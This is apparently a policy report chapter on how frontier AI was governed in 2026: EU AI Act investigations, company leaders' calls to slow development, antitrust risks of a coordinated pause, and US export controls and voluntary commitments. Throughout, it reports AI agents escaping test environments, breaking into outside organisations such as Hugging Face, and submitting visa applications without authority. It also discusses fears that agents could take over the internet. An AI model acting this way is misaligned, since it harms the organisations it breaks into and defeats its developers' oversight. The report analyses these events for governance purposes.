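The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In late August it confirmed that it had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety measures, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Unlike a summit host, the Commission could send the same questions to companies that had never agreed to answer them.

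### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten test runs of its own.

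According to a Euronews report recounted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the replies.

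It is unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but this is unlikely to help OpenAI or Anthropic much, since both build models to sell. A second exclusion is more useful to them because it covers all research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority.

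The second exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions". An agent that has broken into another organisation's computers is acting in the real world, but the companies can reply that they never meant to test it there. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

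Both companies also signed the code, whose safety measures apply before release. But the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code does not create or extend legal obligations. If a court decided that the Act does not cover testing, signing the code would not change that.

The answer may depend on which models were running. If one of them was already for sale in Europe, the exclusion for work before market release would not obviously apply. If not, the companies' position is stronger, though the law is unsettled there too. Pistillo, who works at the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote before the incidents that it was an open question whether the Act applies to models used only inside a company. He thinks testing a new model probably falls outside the Act, but using it for the company's own work, such as legal or personnel tasks, arguably falls inside. The distinction matters because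 a model can be available internally for a long time before its release, as GPT-4 was for six months at OpenAI.

A broad exemption is reasonable in some respects, because developers have to test dangerous abilities to find them, and a company that expects a fine for an accident may test less or keep the accident quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves. But the fact that the models were still in testing did not reduce the harm to the organisations that the agents broke into. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will have very little say over how developers build their models, even though it will have strong powers over what they sell in Europe.

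### Whether the rules spread

The EU has sometimes influenced companies far outside its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect. It can happen when companies apply EU rules everywhere because separate versions of a product would cost too much, or when other governments copy the rules.

Chatham House concludes that the effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Its evidence is mainly about governments. Many that might have followed the EU have instead given up on strict regulation, worked through regional bodies or made their own arrangements with the United States or China. This evidence does not rule out an effect through companies.

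Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views on whether the EU's AI rules will affect how companies behave elsewhere. Christoph (2026) argues that AI rules are easier to confine to Europe than data protection was. Companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data to comply with the EU's privacy law, and then had little reason to keep a weaker set for other countries. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra documents only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) argues that signatories to the EU's code of practice will follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a different model for each market would cost too much.

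Iradukunda is probably right about the safety chapter. It would make little sense to protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe, or to test a model for dangerous abilities and ignore the results elsewhere. Christoph also makes an exception for frontier models if the EU specifies its requirements early enough to influence their design. But it is hard to know how much credit the EU deserves, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the code existed.

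Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but not to the EU until July. In September 2024, Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Both decisions had more to do with data protection than with the AI Act, but a developer could respond to the Act in the same way. Withholding a model would cost the developer European sales but also deprive Europeans of the model, so the EU's threat to exclude a model is weakest when Europe badly needs it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would have been less able to find flaws in European software if Anthropic had not offered it access to Mythos.

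The EU has already made concessions on other parts of the Act, amid pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic open, they will show whether the Commission is prepared to use those powers against large American companies.

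### What other states have enacted

Schwab and colleagues studied 19 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including Kenya, Peru, Britain and Japan, and added the EU as a twentieth. They searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft legislation up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models or checking claims about them, prohibiting and detecting harmful uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing, so that readers would not mistake a lack of provisions for a gap in the research.

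Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. By Finnemore and Sikkink's method of counting states, this would be well past a tipping point. But only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

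Most of the rules apply to companies that use AI or sell services based on it, and four in five of the bodies responsible for the rules had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. This is understandable, because a bank regulator already knows the banks it supervises and can question them about a chatbot, while the chatbot's developer may have no office in the country. Several governments have created bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

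The prohibitions are similarly limited, because they cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. For example, a ban on using AI to make sexual images of children lets the police act once somebody has made them, whereas a ban on releasing models that can easily make such images would require someone to test each model before release.

The figures should be read with care because the study counts France and Germany separately, although EU law already binds the developers that sell there, and leaves out defence. It also counts provisions without weighting them, so a minor reporting rule counts as much as a major duty. Some countries may soon go further. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding obligations for developers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

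The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, thinks such countries should concentrate on how people use AI, because their domestic rules never did much to constrain frontier developers and now do harm. Schwab and colleagues think governments can close many of the gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. A country with a small market risks less by asking for something developers already produce. A company that has written a safety report for the EU could send a copy to Kenya's government at almost no cost, and would have little reason to withdraw from the country over it.

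## The 2026 call by AI company leaders to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea in some form. The proposal came from leaders of the companies it would apply to, whereas campaigners or governments usually propose a norm and then have to persuade those it targets. Each company was still wary of slowing down if the others did not.

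### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his call. First, AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and he feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little use for a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

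Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said would require government support. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

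On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period in which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safeguards were not ready.

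Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to become decisively powerful. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers and older models could keep working during each wait.

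### What the others answered

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same kind of access, Constantin (2026) reported on 12 September in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made no specific promises in their replies. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hassabis thought the direction was right but said the details still had to be worked out.

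Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human intelligence, can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles behind the proposal. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

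They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. This is more precise than the words "severe" or "acceptable" in many safety frameworks. But companies would have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Two models with equal scores can also behave very differently after developers train them to act as agents. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

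OpenAI wants shared rules because cautious companies would otherwise fall behind less cautious ones. In September, when an agent escaped a training environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin reports that OpenAI says this came "at a real competitive cost".

### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies' safety policies already included competitor clauses, which let a company relax a safeguard if rivals do not keep it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the release of any model whose remaining risk OpenAI rated above "medium", whatever other companies did. In an April 2025 revision, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

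OpenAI attached conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI argued that once a dangerous system is available without protection, strict safeguards on a second one prevent less harm. This is reasonable if the two systems have the same abilities, but less so if the second is easier to use or can do something the first cannot.

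Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained a similar exception in a footnote since October 2024. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, made a larger change. Anthropic had previously promised to stop training any model it could not make safe enough. According to Time magazine's summary of the new version, Anthropic would "delay" development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

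By June, Anthropic had added an offer, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The table lists these terms alongside the promises that followed.

| Date | Company | Restraint | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Keep full safeguards on high-risk models | No rival releases a comparable model without them |
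| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay development when catastrophic risk is significant | Anthropic is in the lead |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic | Slow or pause development | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Pause training and testing of its most capable models | None |
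| November 2026 | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before using a new model to improve others; postpone training | None |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Limit how capable superintelligence becomes | Frontier developers share the limits |

Apart from OpenAI's pause and perhaps Anthropic's postponement, the companies did alone what cost them little and made the expensive steps depend on others.

Competitor clauses can discourage companies from weakening a standard. Suppose three developers each keep a safeguard at strength 10, on an invented scale, and each may weaken its own to just above the weakest rival's. If one drops to 4 to save time, the other two can drop to 5, and the first company loses most of its advantage. A company that foresees this has less reason to weaken its safeguard. Oye thought small groups could use this kind of punishment, though here it also makes the public less safe.

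The same clauses can let all three companies weaken their safeguards at once. If a fourth company that never made any promise releases a comparable model with a safeguard level of 2, the other three can all drop to 3 without breaking their policies. An open-weight developer could easily be that fourth company. Nothing in the clauses would bring the three back to 10 if the fourth improved. OpenAI's conditions slow this decline, because the company must confirm the danger and announce the change, but how far safeguards fall still depends on the least careful developer.

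Under Anthropic's condition about leading, no company in a close race would have to delay, because each could plausibly say that it is not clearly ahead. An offer to pause if others do could work better, since several companies with matching offers could all stop at the same time, but each would need proof that the others had stopped. Embedded evaluators might eventually provide that proof, which is why Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace.

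### Why slowing down together may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead, a legal scholar who works on AI policy, warns that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

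A safety argument might fail even in a court willing to weigh benefits. An American engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat frontier AI more leniently, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any sale. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

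The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to stop, there would be no agreement for a court to punish, but also little assurance that anyone would stop. A signed agreement would give more assurance but carry the greatest legal risk. As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. The terms that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for leaving, generally also help prove that an illegal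 agreement exists.

Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold certain conversations about safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman had a good case for not waiting on most safety work, because companies can share testing methods or warn each other about an attack without restricting what anyone sells. His case was weaker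 for the second step of Amodei's plan, in which competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products.

On 18 September four subscribers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an injunction. Their evidence is public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, Altman's reply as the acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they would not need to under the stricter rule for output limits.

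The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Competitors can legally reach the same conclusion independently, and the public replies to Amodei did not set a common rate of progress or a date for slowing down. Lehane's statement could help them more, depending on what the three companies had discussed. The suit may discourage cooperation even if it fails, because company lawyers now have reason to object when an executive publicly welcomes a rival's proposal.

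Some critics of an exemption would still let the companies talk about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but also proposes a way to structure safety talks. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests instead that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, issue guidance on when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause.

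Guidance would reassure companies about federal prosecutors, but it would not bind state attorneys general or prevent customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. A law requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would solve more of the problem, because a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. The companies it covered would also no longer need competitor clauses among themselves.

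### Alarm or advantage

The companies' leaders may have called for a slowdown because they are alarmed by what they are building, because they want to protect their position, or both. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown would help the leading company stay ahead, and safety rules could raise rivals' costs. Karpf's main objection, that companies should not regulate themselves, would apply even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

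Anthropic's share offering does not settle the question, because a warning that the company's product might become uncontrollable could frighten investors or impress them with its power. Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. On 30 November, when it announced the waiting period and the training delay, the shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice, since the shares would more likely have fallen if it had threatened Anthropic's lead.

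The companies' spending shows how strongly they expect to grow. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that, in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power. Many of these agreements run for years, and Anthropic made them before the September essay. It can use the computers to serve customers or test safety as well as to train models. But a company with bills that large needs its revenue to grow quickly, so a long pause would be very expensive even if its leaders believed in it.

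By the end of November, Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and Amodei had not proposed a halt to releases. Training decisions would be better evidence of the companies' sincerity. Anthropic's six-week postponement and OpenAI's September pause both suggest they were sincere, though OpenAI was also responding to a security failure that it would have had to fix anyway.

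The laws that companies ask for are better evidence of their intentions, because binding rules would be hard for them to abandon later. In June, three months before the slowdown call, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that policy had to catch up with the technology. He wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

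Other parts of his proposals would not help Anthropic in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that a company that complies with AI regulation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that wanted rules mainly for protection would have good reason to ask instead for one national standard and immunity for companies that meet it. The waiting period also seems likely to burden the leading company most. Anthropic's own version applies to models that advance the frontier, and a law with the same wording would let a company that was catching up use its newest model at once.

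Some of the companies' own researchers were also alarmed. Days before the September essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and stayed, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a statement that is hard to explain as promotion because the company was about to sell shares.

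OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared international standards but also listed an automated AI researcher among the things the company was trying to build. OpenAI wants people to stay involved in the process and hopes the automated researcher will help with safety, but the same technology could make progress too fast to supervise.

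On this evidence, Amodei's alarm is probably sincere, and his proposals would place real burdens on Anthropic if they became law. Without a law, Anthropic has done much less. The difference between its own 14 days and the 60 to 90 it recommends for everyone suggests how far the company thinks it can restrain itself while its competitors remain free to ignore the norm. The difference doesn't show bad faith, since Schelling's hockey players also wanted a rule they would not follow alone.

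### Who could stop a project

A promise to stop is only useful if somebody can carry it out. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. They must also be answerable if they fail to act. Different groups now hold these abilities. The companies build models and decide what to do with them. Outside evaluators can inspect, warn and publish, but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate only within their borders, and investors mostly reward speed.

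Embedded evaluators would therefore improve detection without giving anyone new the authority to halt a training run. Inside a company, the chief executive presumably has that authority, but Rosenbacke and colleagues want each company to say publicly who can halt a run, what would trigger the decision and whether it would hold if competitors continued. To answer the last question honestly, a company with a competitor clause would have to say whether its stopping rule limits danger or only keeps it from going further than its competitors.

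They ask for a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. They also say that a company that has never stopped anything should admit it. They compare the arrangement to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown, and to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production without being punished. The OpenAI incident shows why authority alone is not enough. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July, so a person with the power to stop the agents might have had no reason to use it.

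Publishing these answers requires no agreement with rivals, so a company could do it without an antitrust waiver. It also reveals little about a model's capabilities and does not oblige anyone to slow down. But a company could comply without changing much, for example by naming a chief executive who has never refused a launch and whose fortune depends on the share price. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that publication is only a start. They would follow it with contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to stop a project, and then with a law. Banking supervision developed in roughly this way, starting as an agreement among the banks that statute later made binding. However, a supervisor hired by one developer could not stop its rivals from carrying on.

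## The United States as home state

A supervisor could get power over every leading developer only from the American government. Other governments can persuade these American companies or fine them over what they sell locally. The United States, as their home state, can also compel them to act, shield them from foreign demands, or forbid them to meet those demands. The EU has used this last power since 1996 to prohibit its own companies from obeying certain American sanctions.

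A norm sponsored by other governments depends on how the United States, as home state, uses its powers over frontier AI companies. This dependence matters more because the US government has no settled view of what those companies should do. In 2026 it punished Anthropic for restricting the use of its model, then stopped Anthropic from offering its best models to foreigners, then asked the whole industry to police itself.

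| Date in 2026 | Measure | Aimed at | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ban on federal use of Claude, and a "supply-chain risk" label | Anthropic | Binding on federal agencies; pressure on defence contractors |
| 2 June | Executive order on government access before release | Developers of the most capable models | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Export-control letter | Anthropic | Binding |
| By 26 June | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None stated |
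| 29 September | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Six companies | "Morally binding" |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold Claude to the US military but did not want it used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. The Department of Defense wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to give way (The National, 2026). In February the administration banned federal agencies from using any Anthropic product and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to LeoDex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls*. The label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems, but Anthropic received it because of its usage policies rather than a security breach.

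The department had a serious argument. Unlike a software supplier, an elected government answers to voters and courts for how its army fights. Officers also cannot rely on a tool that the seller may refuse to let them use. Anthropic could reply that any seller may set terms, and that it knew better than its customer how often Claude makes mistakes. If the department disliked the terms, it could have bought from another company. The label went further by putting pressure on defence contractors to drop Claude too.

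Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public position. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case. Both rulings concerned what the government could do during the litigation, so they did not settle how far it may go in punishing a supplier for the terms it sets.

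Many governments want an international rule on autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's limits would have supported one. Any other American developer that adopted such a rule could expect similar treatment, and its rivals could take the business. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department almost immediately, though it said the agreement contained similar limits.

### Access before release

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order's third section directs the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies then design a framework under which a developer may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order also sets up a clearinghouse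 through which companies and the operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and repair them.

Just Security, an American law and policy journal, points out that the word "voluntary" appears in both provisions and that the order says it creates no mandatory licensing. The administration had little choice, because a president cannot require permits for a new product without a law that allows it, and the order does not invoke one. Just Security expected the courts to block any attempt to require permits without such a law.

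The administration presented the voluntary design as a matter of principle. The White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that government should partner with innovators rather than stifle them, and that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. There is some justification for the secrecy, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train towards it or show attackers what to look for. But the secrecy also prevents the framework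 from working as an international norm, because other governments cannot copy the standard and customers cannot tell whether a developer has met it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5 (Brennan Center 2026). On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a much stronger instrument by signing an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic. Such a letter notifies a single company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules might not restrict. In 2022, the Commerce Department had used these letters to stop NVIDIA from selling certain chips to China before it issued a rule for all companies.

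According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The letter could cover Anthropic's own foreign employees, even in its US offices, because American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

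Export controls had usually covered transfers of technology, such as chips or designs, but a person who asks Claude a question over the internet receives an answer, not the model. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls extending these controls to the use of a model unprecedented, and says it raises legal questions about whether Washington can decide who uses an AI system. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter, so outsiders at first had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

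Although the restriction concerned foreigners, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, probably because it had no reliable way to tell which users were American. Online services have a customer's payment card details and rough location but seldom a record of their nationality. Anthropic announced the order and the shutdown on the same day, so customers had no time to prepare.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the evidence behind the order was thin. Anthropic said it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The government then relied on verbal evidence and produced no report of an expert evaluation. Its concern was still understandable, given the earlier Mythos model's skill at finding software flaws. But a company has less reason to cooperate with testing again if a good result does not protect it.

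The Commerce Department authorised access for specific trusted partners before it lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the government on a protocol for its models. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

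Foreign users lost access to the Mythos and Fable models for less than three weeks, and they could still use other models, which the letter did not cover. The more lasting harm was to their confidence that a model they had paid for would still work the next day. A bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Nairobi had no part in the dispute and no obvious way to appeal. Foreign organisations that used the models to look for flaws in their own software would also have had to stop, even if the flaws were urgent.

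### A licence in practice

The government then influenced OpenAI's plans without any published order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-advisory firm RANE, reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

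OpenAI made that decision two weeks after Anthropic lost the use of its two best models. It had good reason to expect a letter of its own if it refused, whether or not anyone threatened one. This is why Lawfare, in an October analysis, called the arrangement a licensing system in practice. The formal framework is voluntary, but the government can use export controls to stop a release it dislikes.

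Organisations that often disagree about regulation share this reading. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, says the framework is voluntary in name only, and the Cato Institute calls it licensing "in disguise". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had described the order as a de facto preapproval regime when Trump signed it.

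The government's power resembles that of a licensing agency, but its rules are less like those of a licensing system. A normal licensing law states what an applicant must show, how long the agency may take and where to appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. A developer therefore bears much of the burden of licensing but cannot plan for it. Two interventions in one month do not prove that every release needs approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, though the public cannot tell what they agreed to beforehand.

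### The Joint Commitment

The administration chose a much milder approach after the summer's AI accidents and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. On 29 September Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House, where he and six of them signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

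webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
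3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This resembles how banks manage financial risk, with separate people to take risks, check them and audit the checks. It improves on the Seoul commitments by requiring outside audits and making identifiable board members responsible. But it lacks their risk thresholds and their rule for stopping. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring works and still have no grounds to object when the company releases a model that the monitoring has correctly identified as dangerous.

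Internal teams also need company leaders who listen to them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted, depending on how independent its members were. The text lets each company decide how independent those members must be.

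The government announced no means of enforcement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. If someone misused a model, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the agreement's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

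Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start" and that Zuckerberg used similar words. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead treated it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility.

The administration has done more to follow up on the agreement than a purely symbolic one would require. In October a White House task force began work with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

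The September text had no deadlines, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in early December. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies should have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

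The December deadline should be easy to meet for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised outside evaluators employee-like access. The other four may have more to do. As with the Seoul commitments, outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an evaluator, but not how much the evaluator can see or whether anyone acts on its findings. A company that misses the deadline will disappoint the US government, which, unlike Britain and South Korea, can cut off the company's exports and federal contracts.

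### Why Washington prefers promises

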